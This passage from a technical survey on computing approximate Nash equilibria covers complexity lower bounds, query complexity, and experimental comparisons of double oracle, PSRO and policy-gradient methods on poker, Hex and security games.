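For fixed ε, this *quasipolynomial* time grows faster than any polynomial in N but much more slowly than 2ᴺ. The difference appears only in large games. For N = 1,000 and ε = 0.25, the sharper count of the sampling theorem's failure probabilities gives s = 296, so there are about 10⁶⁰⁰ pairs of lists to try, even if the order within each list is ignored. Trying every pair of supports, with a linear program for each, takes about 10⁶⁰² attempts and finds an exact equilibrium. For N = 1,000,000, there are at most 10⁵⁷⁰⁰ pairs of lists and about 10⁶⁰²⁰⁰⁰ pairs of supports. Neither method is practical, but the first is interesting because its running time may be close to the best possible.

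### Is the exponent optimal?

For a small constant ε, Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein showed in 2015, under two conjectures, that no algorithm runs in time N^(o(log N)). When ε shrinks as N grows, the same technique gave an exponent of only about log N/ε, compared with log N/ε² for exhaustive search. At ε = 0.01, the two exponents differ by a factor of 100. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, closed the gap in September 2026. Let ε(N) tend to zero gradually, but more slowly than 1/√N. Then under the same two conjectures, for every constant c > 0, no algorithm finds an ε(N)-Nash equilibrium of every two-player game in time

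N^((log N/ε(N)²)^(1−c)).

A faster algorithm may still save logarithmic factors in the exponent, but it cannot lower the power of log N/ε².

The first conjecture is called *PCP for PPAD*. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) states it for circuits whose gates add, copy or compare numbers between 0 and 1 and may feed into one another in loops. The conjecture is that assigning a number to every gate is PPAD-hard even if a small constant fraction of the gates may be completely wrong and the rest need only be approximately correct. OpenAI published a proof on September 25, 2026, as Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models*. The proof makes the circuit only slightly larger than the problem it encodes, as a running-time bound requires, so Golowich's theorem now depends only on the second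 conjecture.

That conjecture, the *exponential time hypothesis for PPAD*, is that finding the end of a path takes time exponential in the size of the program that describes the network, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The exponential time hypothesis for the satisfiability problem 3SAT was shown to be false in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) explains that algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic solve 3SAT with n variables in time 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)). This does not refute the version for PPAD, which concerns a different problem and already allows for savings of that size, but it weakens the case for trusting such hypotheses without proof.

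It also weakens a result about finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the highest total payoff. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein had shown that doing this in time N^(o(log N)) would refute the 3SAT hypothesis, but refuting that hypothesis is no longer an obstacle. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing it with the older, weaker hypothesis that satisfiability with inputs of length L cannot be solved in time 2^(L^(1−c)) for any c > 0. Under that hypothesis, the same reduction should still rule out time N^((log N)^(1−c)).

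### Asymmetric blocks

Golowich's proof starts from a game with m small players on each side. Each small player has two actions, +1 and −1, and interacts with at most three small players on the other side. Under the two conjectures, finding strategies that are close to best responses for nearly all the small players takes time about 2ᵐ, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The proof encodes this game as a two-player game in which each player represents one side.

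In the older packing, each big player names a block of k small players and an action for each of them, so it needs N ≈ 2ᵏ actions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Two blocks have about k²/m links between them. The payoffs that carry information about the small game shrink by that factor, so an ε-Nash equilibrium gives a solution only if ε is below about k²/m. With k ≈ log N, this allows m ≈ (log N)²/ε, and 2ᵐ becomes N^(log N/ε).

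Golowich makes the blocks unequal. The left player's side has t large blocks of h small players each, and the right player's side has h small blocks of t players each, with th ≈ m. Every pair of blocks then has a bounded number of links, about one on average. But a large block has 2ʰ possible settings, far too many to give each its own action.

The left player therefore uses only a few patterns and reaches the other settings by mixing. Take a block of four. It has 16 settings, but the eight patterns

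(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1)

and their negatives are enough. The setting (1, 1, 1, −1) is not on the list, but an equal mixture of the first three patterns and the negative of the fourth averages to (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, −1/2). That is the missing setting at half strength. For a block of h, where h is a power of 2, 2h such patterns represent every setting at strength 1/√h. About h⁴ · 2ᵗ patterns represent every setting at strength ¼√(t/h), which is about t/(4√m).

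The left player now needs about 2ᵗ actions, as in the older packing with blocks of size t, but the payoffs shrink only to about t/(4√m) instead of t²/m. With m = 1,000,000 and t = 10, the payoffs are about 0.0025 instead of 0.0001. If ε ≈ t/√m and t ≈ log N, then m ≈ (log N)²/ε², and 2ᵐ becomes N^(log N/ε²).

Both players also have extra actions that punish an opponent who neglects some blocks. The right player has others that punish mixtures stronger than the patterns can represent in general. Without them, an equilibrium might not correspond to any strategies of the small players. Golowich prompted GPT-5.6 to produce the proofs, then rewrote them because the first version was extremely hard to read.

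The theorem describes the worst case as N grows, so it doesn't establish how hard it is to solve an ordinary restricted game with a few hundred actions.

### Why low regret is no longer enough

In a zero-sum game, the payments cancel when the two players' regrets are added, and the sum is the exploitability of their average strategies. In other two-player games the payments don't generally cancel, so the players can have no regret even when their average strategies are not an equilibrium. Suppose the players of the meeting game both go up in odd rounds and both go down in even rounds. Each earns 2 per round on average, and the better fixed action, always going up, would have earned 1.5, so neither has any regret. But each player's average strategy is to go up half the time. If they play these strategies independently, each earns only 1 on average and could earn 1.5 by always going up.

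Fictitious play can fail to converge. Lloyd Shapley found an example in 1964 that amounts to rock-paper-scissors in which a win earns 1 and a loss or tie earns 0. If the first round is rock against paper, the players soon stop tying. Both then repeat their actions until the loser switches to the action that beats the winner's, which starts a new run. Each run eventually becomes about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so the frequencies of their actions keep oscillating and never approach the only equilibrium, in which each player uses all three actions equally.

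If each player sees only their own payoffs and the opponent's moves, no learning rule reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium quickly in every game. Göös and Rubinstein proved in 2018 that two players with N actions each, who know only their own payoff matrices, must exchange N^(2−o(1)) bits to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium, for some constant ε. If a round reveals one action per player, or about 2 log₂ N bits, reaching the equilibrium takes nearly N² rounds in the worst case. In zero-sum games, a number of rounds proportional to log N is enough.

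### Coarse correlated equilibria

Low regret does lead to a weaker kind of equilibrium. In an ε-*coarse correlated equilibrium*, a joint distribution μ selects the actions of all players together, and no player can gain more than ε by committing in advance to one fixed action d:

E[payoff of p when p plays d and the others follow μ] ≤ E[payoff of p when everyone follows μ] + ε,

for every player p and every d. In the meeting game, a public coin that sends both players up or both down is an example with ε = 0. It earns each player 2, while committing to up earns 1.5 and committing to down earns 0.5. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the players' choices depend on a shared signal. Without that signal, each is left with the private coin toss that the other could exploit.

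The record of joint play over T rounds is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when every player's average regret is at most ε. With multiplicative weights and payoffs between 0 and 1, reaching one takes ln N/(2ε²) rounds for any number of players, or 3,466 rounds for N = 2¹⁰⁰ and ε = 0.1. Each round still updates all N weights. Hazan and Koren's learner works against any opponent, so in a two-player game both players can use it to reach such an equilibrium in time of order √N/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

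Assos and colleagues give bounds that do not involve N, for a version of double oracle with k players. The oracle returns a player's best response to a record of the others' joint play. For payoffs of 0 and 1 and Littlestone dimension D, the number of rounds is at most

C^(kD/ε³),

up to logarithmic factors, where C is a constant. Round t takes on the order of k log t/ε² best-response calls. The corresponding bound for zero-sum games was C^(D/ε²). With two players, D = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 2,000 instead of 100, so the bound shows that the method terminates in some infinite games but says little about its speed. The guarantee is also weaker, since the output is only coarse correlated.

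### Counting queries

Another way to measure difficulty is to count an algorithm's queries to the game and ignore its computation. *Learning Convex Partitions and Computing Game-theoretic Equilibria from Best Response Queries* (Goldberg and Marmolejo-Cossío, 2018) studies algorithms that never see payoffs. Each query specifies a mixed strategy for one player and returns a best response for the other. The goal is an ε-*well-supported* Nash equilibrium, in which every action a player uses earns within ε of that player's best response. This is stricter than an ε-Nash equilibrium, which allows a player to use a very bad action with small probability.

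In the meeting game, the second player's best response changes from down to up when the first player goes up with probability 1/4. A binary search with ten queries locates that point to within about 0.001. With more actions, a player's best responses divide the set of the opponent's mixed strategies into convex regions, and a generalised binary search finds their boundaries. If one player has a fixed number of actions and the other has n, an ε-approximate equilibrium can be found with a number of queries polynomial in n and log(1/ε). Finitely many queries typically can't find an exact equilibrium, because they only narrow the location of a boundary to a small interval.

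The link between equilibria and convex regions no longer holds with more than two players. For n players with k actions each, Goldberg and Marmolejo-Cossío give a bound of order n(nk/ε)^(nk) queries, which is about 10¹¹ for three players with two actions each and ε = 0.1. When there are two players and both have very many actions, Hazan and Koren's √N lower bound still applies, because zero-sum games are a special case.

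A game with many players can be too large to write down even if each player has few actions. With n players and two actions each, there are 2ⁿ combinations of actions. A *payoff query* specifies one combination and returns every player's payoff. In *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, Babichenko (2018) proved that finding an ε-well-supported Nash equilibrium takes 2^(Ω(n)) such queries for some constant ε, even for randomised algorithms with unlimited computing power. The proof constructs a game that encodes the search for the end of a hidden path on an n-dimensional cube.

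The explicit constants are weak. For n players with two actions each, the proof gives an exponent of about n/22,170 at an error of one in 14 million, so the bound exceeds a million queries only above about 440,000 players. The proof shows that the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of players, but it doesn't show that games with a hundred players are hard.

*Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Cheng and Tang, 2015) extends the result to ordinary ε-Nash equilibria with constant ε, proving a lower bound of 2^(Ω(n/log n)) queries. The proof replaces each player with a group whose majority vote counts as the original player's action. For 100 players with two actions and ε = 0.01, each group has 80 members. In an ordinary ε-Nash equilibrium, one player may often use a bad action, but a majority of a large group rarely does. An equilibrium of the larger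 game therefore yields a well-supported equilibrium of the original game.

Approximate correlated equilibria take far fewer payoff queries to find. A randomised algorithm based on regret finds one using a number of queries polynomial in n, which covers only a tiny fraction of the 2ⁿ combinations of actions. The algorithm must be randomised, because Hart and Nisan proved that deterministic algorithms need exponentially many queries.

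The exponential lower bounds assume that an algorithm knows nothing about the game except the answers to its queries. Many large games, such as the route game, have short descriptions. Babichenko cites Goldberg and Roth's result that, for such games, the number of queries needed is at most polynomial in the length of the description, the number of players and the number of actions. But their algorithm needs a lot of computation between queries, and Rubinstein proved that finding an approximate well-supported equilibrium in games with short descriptions is PPAD-hard.

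## Experiments where the error can be computed exactly

Double oracle has no useful general bound on its number of rounds, so only experiments can show how well it does on a particular kind of game. Exploitability is a good error measure for these experiments because computing it takes only two exact best responses.

Computing the error exactly requires exact best responses, which limits the size of the games. In the studies below, researchers list every action (up to 9,880 per player), walk through the whole game tree (up to about 350,000 decision points), or run an integer-programming solver until it has proved that no better route exists, which has worked for games with around 10¹⁰ routes. These tests can show how many rounds and how much time an algorithm needs, how long the lists grow, and how many actions the final strategies use. They show much less about games so large that the oracle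 makes mistakes. The results are also biased towards easy games, because a run that hits the time limit produces no final list to study.

### A robot and hidden sensors

The oldest of these tests is in the paper that introduced the algorithm. McMahan and colleagues used a map of a hall at Carnegie Mellon University, set up with boxes and overturned tables for robot laser tag. The robot picks a path from a fixed start to a goal, and the opponent picks one of k placements for a sensor. The robot receives a penalty of 1 for an ordinary step and an extra 10 to 20 for entering a cell in the sensor's view. The robot's oracle is a shortest-path routine, and the opponent's oracle checks every placement.

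| Grid | Sensor placements k | Full linear program | Double oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835 s | 10.5 s | 30 |
| 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266 s | 10.2 s | 14 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 16 | not attempted | 39.8 s | 17 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | not attempted | 41.1 s | 15 |

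The full linear program here has one constraint for each cell and direction of movement instead of listing paths, so double oracle was compared with a good method. Double oracle was still 12 to 476 times faster. Some of that advantage came from the computer, which had 512 megabytes of memory and ran short on the three largest programs that McMahan and colleagues tried to solve directly. The biggest of them has about 244,000 constraints, which is small for a modern solver.

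The round counts don't depend on the hardware and are more informative. The largest grid has 25 times as many cells as the smallest and astronomically more paths, yet with 32 placements the algorithm needed 15 rounds on both. On the smallest grid, going from 32 placements to 328 raised the count from 15 rounds to 47. The number of placements matters more than the size of the grid partly because, with k placements, the robot never needs to mix more than k paths. The opponent's strategy can rely mostly on even fewer options. In one solution that McMahan and colleagues plotted, four of the 32 possible placements carry 99% of the probability.

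### Routes on street maps

Černý and colleagues tested double oracle with integer-programming oracles on route games in which an arrest ends play. They ran each game until exploitability fell below 0.001 or six hours had passed. The maps were a 5 × 5 grid, Lower Manhattan (87 locations), Minnewaska State Park in New York (138) and Bakhmut, Ukraine (721). A linear program over all the routes could not solve even modest games in that time.

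The final lists were at most two to five times as long as the supports of the equilibria, so the algorithm added few useless routes. To keep the integer programs small, Černý and colleagues also tried deleting any route that had stayed out of the restricted equilibrium for 50 rounds. Almost no routes met this condition, because most routes after the first fifty or so kept returning to later equilibria. They returned because different combinations of routes worked well together and the algorithm improved each combination in turn.

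The solver usually finds a good route quickly and spends most of its time proving that no better one exists, so Černý and colleagues stopped it after one second, added whatever route it had found, and required an exact answer only every twentieth round. On Lower Manhattan, this made the whole run up to about three times faster, and the final lists were almost the same length. A run could end only after an exact answer, because an unfinished search can understate the exploitability.

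Larger games did not always take longer to solve. In the state park game, a poacher heads for animal habitats and a ranger tries to intercept. As Černý and colleagues allowed longer routes, the running time grew at first, then fell at around 10¹⁰ routes. The extra steps let the poacher reach a spot beside a valuable habitat, and the equilibrium became simpler because the poacher went there nearly every time. When they changed the formula for animal values so that no spot could be worth so much, the running time no longer fell.

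The attacker's incentives mattered as much as the map. In another set of games, the attacker earns γᵗ for leaving the map at step t and nothing if caught. The attacker hurries to an exit when γ is below 1 but does better to linger when γ is above 1, which requires staying unpredictable for as long as possible. On the same 5 × 5 grid, running times, lists and supports all rose steeply once γ passed 1.

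### Plain double oracle against learning rules

Wang and colleagues compared virtual double oracle, which keeps the old weights when a list grows, with online double oracle, which resets them. They used small games and allowed 200 best-response calls per player. To make the comparison fair, they had both methods call the oracle against the opponent's average play over the whole run, unlike the published form of online double oracle.

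Kuhn poker has three cards and one round of betting, and Leduc poker has six cards and two rounds. In Goofspiel the players bid cards for prizes, and in Liar's Dice they bluff about hidden dice. In Blotto each player divides ten soldiers among three battlefields, which can be done in 66 ways. The table gives half the exploitability, with payoffs divided by the largest payoff in the game. The column for discounted weights shows the best result among the discounts β = 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, where a larger β gives past payoffs less weight.

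| Game | Reset weights | Virtual weights | Discounted weights | Plain double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.0019 | 0.0018 | 0.0012 (β = 2) | about 0 |
| Leduc poker | 0.0142 | 0.0097 | 0.0099 (β = 2) | 0.0048 |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.113 (β = 50) | 0.012 |
| Blotto | 0.026 | 0.092 | 0.009 (β = 2) | about 0 |
| Liar's Dice, 5 sides | 0.333 | 0.249 | 0.248 (β = 2) | 0.104 |

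Keeping the old weights usually beat resetting them, but in Blotto it was more than three times worse. Late in a run, virtual weights can put nearly all the probability on a single action. A discount fixes this, but Wang and colleagues chose the best value for each game after seeing the results. On random matrices with 25, 50 and 100 actions per player, β = 5 did best of the tested values at each size. But they used only one matrix per size and varied only the starting actions.

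Wang and colleagues also tested a noisy oracle, replacing its move at each decision point with a random legal one 10% of the time. Virtual weights then did worse than resets in Leduc poker (0.031 against 0.022) and in Goofspiel (0.300 against 0.208), and the heavy discount β = 50 did best in both. This fits the same explanation, since a strong memory retains early, noisy responses.

Plain double oracle did better than all the learning rules in all five games and in a version of Leduc poker with eight cards. This is unsurprising when a list has at most a couple of hundred actions and every payoff is exact. Any advantage of the learning rules would have to appear where payoffs are estimates or the restricted game is hard to solve. Wang and colleagues did not run plain double oracle with the spoiled oracles.

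They also tested the assumption behind their √(k/T) rate, that the total insertion cost grows at most in proportion to the length of the list. The largest ratio of cost to length they saw was 2.8 on 25 × 25 matrices, 3.9 at size 100, 4.0 at size 250, and about 1 in Leduc poker. A constant of 4 would cover all of these, but the matrix sizes span only a factor of ten, so it is hard to tell whether the ratio levels off or keeps growing very slowly.

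### Starting from a learned list

All these runs begin with arbitrary actions and spend their first rounds finding useful ones. An inspector who faces a new version of the same game every week could reuse what earlier runs found. *CAP-DO* tests this on games in which a defender inspects three of T sites and an attacker chooses three to attack. The payoffs include bonuses for attacking certain pairs of sites and penalties for inspecting others together, so they are not sums of separate payoffs for each site. The actions stay the same from game to game while the payoffs change.

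The method first solves 100 training games with double oracle and marks the actions that the algorithm added or kept in its final support. A model learns to predict these marks from the payoffs. For a new game, the model ranks all actions, and ordinary double oracle starts from the top 50 for each player. A game counts as solved when its exploitability, after scaling, is at most 0.05.

With 30 sites (4,060 actions per player) and at most three rounds of additions, the learned starting lists solved 88% of 150 test games. Starting lists chosen by a hand-written rule of thumb solved 74%, and reusing the actions from the most similar training game solved 50%. Ordinary double oracle solved one game, but it had little chance because it started with a much shorter list and could add only three actions per player. With 40 sites (9,880 actions), the learned lists solved 91% and the rule of thumb 53%.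 With a limit of ten rounds, the learned lists solved every game at both sizes. At the larger size they needed an average of 4.4 oracle calls per game, counting both players, compared with 9.3 for the rule of thumb.

The payoffs of the new game help the model rank actions. A model trained without them could learn only which actions tend to be useful in general, and on games with 30 sites it needed about four more rounds of additions per game.

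The final check against all actions is essential. In tests with 16 sites (560 actions), playing the restricted equilibrium of the learned lists without any check left exploitability above 0.10 in 5% of games with the better of two models, and above 0.53 in 5% of games with the simpler one. Checking only the attacker's best response was also insufficient, with a false acceptance rate of 36% for the simpler model. With both checks, exploitability stayed below 0.042 in 95% of games.

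For 40 sites, solving the 100 training games took about 286 seconds, and fitting the better model took another 13. Since each training game took under 3 seconds to solve, the model can save time overall only after roughly another hundred games. The model also scores every action in each new game, which is possible with 9,880 actions but not with 10¹² routes.

### Rules written by a language model

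Double oracle computes best responses to the equilibrium of the restricted game, but responding to other mixtures over the same lists may lead to better actions sooner. Researchers have usually designed the rules for choosing these mixtures by hand. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) searched for them with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that keeps a collection of programs, uses a language model (here Gemini 2.5 Pro) to rewrite one of them, and scores the result. The score was the exploitability after 100 rounds on four small games, with exact oracles and exact payoffs. The search could change the code that chooses the mixture for the next best responses and the code that chooses the mixture reported at the end.

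Li and colleagues call the winning program SHOR-PSRO, after policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the form of double oracle that normally learns its best responses. The program is based on a form of *regret matching*, which plays each action with probability proportional to its positive regret. It then shifts a share of the probability towards the actions with the highest current payoff. Over the first 75 rounds, this share falls from 30% to 5% and a bonus for rarely played actions fades. The reported mixture comes from a separate rule that runs more steps and returns the last mixture instead of the average.

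Most of this machinery turned out to be unnecessary. When Li and colleagues removed the regret matching, exploitability on games outside the training set rose about 19-fold in a typical case. Removing the shift towards the best action, or freezing the schedules, very slightly improved the results on those games. So they wrote a simpler rule, PM-PSRO. Its main change to ordinary regret matching is that it compares an action's payoff with the plain average over the listed actions, instead of with what the current mixture earns. The number of learning steps also grows with the list. On the games outside the training set, exploitability was typically about 13% lower than with the elaborate version.

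The full comparison covers 18 games with up to 347,810 decision points, including the four games used in the search. The games are poker variants, Goofspiel, Liar's Dice, Blotto and the board game Battleship. The two new rules were compared with the uniform mixture, three hand-designed methods and, in two-player games, the exact equilibrium of the restricted game. Both new rules ranked in the top three on every game, and they had the lowest exploitability on 12. Only three of the 18 games have more than two players, so at least nine of those 12 results came from games where the comparison included the exact equilibrium.

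This seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, where the exact equilibrium beat every learning rule. One difference is that the rules of Li and colleagues solve each restricted game from scratch, while the averages in Wang and colleagues' study include play from the early rounds, when the lists were poor. Also, an exact restricted equilibrium isn't always the least exploitable mixture on the lists, as in the third round of the rock-paper-scissors run.

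Li and colleagues also tested 1,000 random games for each combination of number of players and number of actions, and the new rules beat all the others. They left out two-player games because the linear program solves those exactly. They also acknowledge that the rules come from a single run of the search, that most of the test games belong to the same families as the training games, and that no convergence proof exists. Both rules use only the payoffs of the restricted game, so the worst-case construction of Zhang and colleagues still applies to them.

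### Random games can mislead

Games with random payoffs are the easiest test games to produce, but a method's success on them can mean little. Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025) prove part of the reason in *GUARD* and offer more realistic games built from public data.

Suppose two players have n actions each, and every payoff of each player is an independent random number. A pair of actions is an equilibrium if the first player's payoff is the best of n in its column and the second player's is the best of n in its row, which happens with probability 1/n². There are n² pairs, so on average one of them is an equilibrium, whatever n is. The probability that at least one exists tends to 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as n grows. A search for small supports will therefore look very good on such games, although finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete in general.

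The same happens when one player, the leader, commits to a strategy that the other observes. With random payoffs between 0 and 1, the leader's payoff from the opponent's reply to each action is also random. The best of n such payoffs averages n/(n + 1). A leader with 100 actions therefore expects about 0.99 out of a possible 1 without mixing, even though the opponent chooses the reply.

Krever and colleagues based their realistic games on tracking data from elephants in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, and on map and census data for Manhattan's Chinatown. In Chinatown, defenders from five police stations protect 23 pieces of infrastructure. When the defender commits first and a patrol can cover several targets, the defender's optimal strategy had a support of size 9 in the park and 14 in Chinatown. In three randomised versions of each game, the average support size was between 1 and 2. The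 defender lost 0.41 in the realistic Chinatown game and between 0.01 and 0.03 in its randomised versions.

These results are for games that are not zero-sum. The same study found the opposite in zero-sum games, where the realistic games had supports about 40% to 70% as large as those of the random games, and double oracle usually converged faster on the realistic ones. A short calculation suggests why the argument about small supports fails for zero-sum games. A single number determines both players' payoffs, so a pair of single actions is an equilibrium only if its entry is the largest in its column and the smallest in its row. A random 10 × 10 zero-sum game has such an equilibrium with probability about one in 9,000, compared with nearly two in three when the two players' payoffs are unrelated.

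So outside zero-sum games, random games make these methods look better than they are, while random zero-sum matrices, such as those of Wang and colleagues, may make double oracle look slower than it would be on a real map. Two locations are a small sample, though, and Krever and colleagues note that some of their realistic instances are trivial because the defender cannot reach certain targets in time.

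### Why the runs are short

Small supports only partly explain why these experiments ran so much faster than the exponential worst cases, since the bigger-number game is a worst case and its equilibrium uses a single action. Another likely reason is that a single best response can move much further in the games on maps. In the bigger-number game it moves up one place, whereas the best path against a set of sensors can avoid all of them, so that the opponent has to look somewhere quite different. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly, for example by gradually changing the payoffs from one kind of game into the other.

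The learned starting lists give indirect evidence that search is the main difficulty. Starting with 50 well-chosen actions per player out of 9,880, double oracle needed only about one more round of additions on average. The lower bounds also place the difficulty in search.

Plain double oracle can also converge slowly in ordinary games. In Liar's Dice with five-sided dice, where the most a player can win is 1, its exploitability was still about 0.2 after 200 best-response calls per player. The game has only 5,120 decision points, but each round of double oracle adds just one complete plan per player.

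## Experiments with learned best responses

Many games are too large for computing exact best responses, and some are available only as a simulator that plays out a match between two programs. In such games, a player can still train a neural network to beat a given opponent. The trained response is often good, but there is no guarantee of how close it is to a best response, and double oracle's stopping test needs such a guarantee.

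### Double oracle with trained networks

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the exact oracles with training and simulation. In PSRO, an action is a *policy*, a network that takes what a player has seen so far and returns a probability for each legal move.

1. Put one policy on each player's list, such as an untrained network.
2. Play every listed policy against every listed opponent many times, and enter the average payoffs in a table.
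3. Solve the restricted game given by the table, which yields a mixture over the listed policies for each player.
4. Freeze the opponent's mixture and train a new policy against it by reinforcement learning, which makes moves more likely if they led to high payoffs in simulated games. Before each game, draw one opponent policy from the mixture and keep it until the game ends.
5. Do the same for the other player, add both new policies to the lists, and return to step 2 for the new pairs.

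The opponent's mixture is fixed during step 4, so the learner faces an ordinary one-player problem. It does not know which policy the opponent is playing, but it can often infer something about that policy from the opponent's moves.

Training takes most of the computation. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, each new response took 800,000 simulated steps in Leduc poker and 2.4 million in Goofspiel with 13 cards. Filling in the payoff table also takes a lot of computation as the number of policies grows. At 1,000 games per pair of policies, the default in the software library OpenSpiel, 100 policies per player require 10 million games. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) is an attempt to avoid this step.

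### What an inexact response costs

Let x and y be the mixtures from the restricted game, and let i and j be the trained responses of the defender and the attacker. Suppose first that their payoffs are known exactly. The two gains add up to

ε = [(Ay)ᵢ − xᵀAy] + [xᵀAy − (xᵀA)ⱼ] = (Ay)ᵢ − (xᵀA)ⱼ.

If each response is within δ of the best one, the defender's true best response earns at most (Ay)ᵢ + δ, and the attacker's costs at least (xᵀA)ⱼ − δ. Therefore

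exploitability(x, y) ≤ ε + 2δ.

The third round of the rock-paper-scissors run, in which both players choose paper, shows that the bound can be tight. If both trained networks also settle on paper, the reported gains are zero. Scissors would earn either player 1, so δ = 1 and the exploitability is 2.

When the oracles are exact, δ is zero and the reported gap certifies the result. For trained oracles δ is unknown, because measuring it requires the best response that training was supposed to find, so the reported gains only show that exploitability is at least ε. When training stops finding improvements, the players may have reached an equilibrium or the learner may be too weak, and ε is small in either case.

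Sometimes a learned best response is obviously weak. *NashDreamer* (2026) measures exploitability in 13-card Goofspiel by training opponents. In two of ten runs of one method, the trained opponent did worse than the strategy it was meant to improve on, so its training budget was too small. This sign is absent when a mediocre opponent makes a small gain.

Simulated payoffs add another error. If the estimates of (Ay)ᵢ and (xᵀA)ⱼ are each off by at most η, the bound becomes

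exploitability(x, y) ≤ ε + 2δ + 2η,

where ε now comes from the estimates. Errors elsewhere in the table don't enter this bound, but they do shift x and y. If every entry is within η of the truth, the players could gain up to 2η in total from listed actions alone.

The experimenter can control η but not δ. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of an average over 1,000 games by about 0.085, except with probability at most one in a million. Lowering this bound to 0.01 at the same confidence takes about 72,500 games.

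### The 2025 comparison with policy gradients

*Policy-gradient* methods directly adjust a network's move probabilities to favour moves that earned more. In self-play the network plays against itself, with no lists and no restricted game. Many researchers considered this unsound for games with hidden information, because the learner can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back again. In 2023, Samuel Sokota and colleagues got good results from a method called magnetic mirror descent (MMD). Each update maximises the expected payoff minus two penalties, one for moving away from a reference policy such as random play and one for moving away from the current policy.

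In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) noticed that older policy-gradient methods such as PPO have similar components: a bonus for randomness (the *entropy* bonus) and a limit on the size of each update. They suspected that these methods had lost earlier comparisons because they were poorly tuned.

To test this, they wrote a program that computes exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games with 6 to 27 million decision points. Leduc poker, on which the original PSRO paper reported exact exploitability, has 936 decision points. One of the five games is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, played on 3 × 3 boards where players cannot see each other's moves. In Hex, one player tries to connect the top and bottom edges and the other tries to connect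 the left and right edges. Each board game has a version in which a player who picks an occupied cell tries again, and an *abrupt* version in which that player loses the turn.

The seven algorithms were three policy-gradient methods (PPO, PPG and MMD), PSRO, one method based on fictitious play, one based on counterfactual regret minimisation, and R-NaD, a less standard regularised method. For each algorithm and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 random settings three times each, then ran the five best settings ten more times. Each run lasted 10 million steps, and the 7,000 runs together took more than 345,000 processor hours.

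The three policy-gradient methods did best and were about equal. PSRO did badly in both versions of tic-tac-toe and in abrupt Hex. In ordinary Hex, several settings found an equilibrium in some runs and failed in others. Head-to-head matches gave similar results, with PSRO among the weakest.

Another test varied how many games each PSRO response trained for. The table gives exploitability as half the sum of the two gains. Exploitability reaches its maximum of 1 when a best response wins every game from either side. The "best tenth" is the 10th percentile over 50 settings.

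| Game | 125–8,000 games per response: best tenth | Median | 2,500–160,000 games: best tenth | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Hex | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

A typical PSRO run was about as exploitable as a strategy can be. MMD's exploitability after 10 million steps was about 0.14 in tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Hex. Those two figures come from play against trained opponents, so they may be too low, but the difference from PSRO is large.

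### What PSRO's defenders can say

The total budget was small for PSRO, which has to solve a new learning problem for every policy it adds. Zhang and colleagues used 2.4 million steps per response in Goofspiel, and at that rate 10 million steps are enough for four responses. In their runs, ordinary PSRO kept improving long after 10 million steps. The best mixture of the policies on its lists had an estimated exploitability of 0.58 after 19 million steps and 0.19 after 154 million.

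With a budget of 10 million steps, longer training for each response left fewer rounds. A 3 × 3 game lasts at least five moves, so if each move counts as a step, 160,000 games use at least 800,000 steps, and the whole budget covers at most twelve responses. But a network learns little from 125 games. Neither extreme worked within this budget, and the table can't show what a larger one would have done. Preliminary runs by Rudolph and colleagues suggested that all seven algorithms kept improving beyond 10 million steps, so more training might not have closed the gap.

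Tuning is harder to judge. Rudolph and colleagues expected PSRO to lose and ask readers to scrutinise how they tuned it. They tried the same number of settings for every algorithm, but the policy-gradient methods started from an entropy bonus that earlier work had found effective in such games. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries use 0.01 or less. PSRO's responses came only from DQN, a method that learns the value of each move. Rudolph and colleagues also tested only the original PSRO, although dozens of variants exist. A well-tuned modern variant might do much better, but that would have to be shown on these games.

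The choice of games is a weaker defence. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that four of their five games are closely related. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes the games as needing little exploration, and offers longer ones with rewards that are harder to find. But its remedy is for policy-gradient methods, so it gives no evidence that PSRO would cope better with the longer games. Exploitability is also hard to compute exactly for larger versions of the same games. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses abrupt Hex on a 3 × 3 board because that is the largest size for which exact exploitability could be computed on a reasonable budget.

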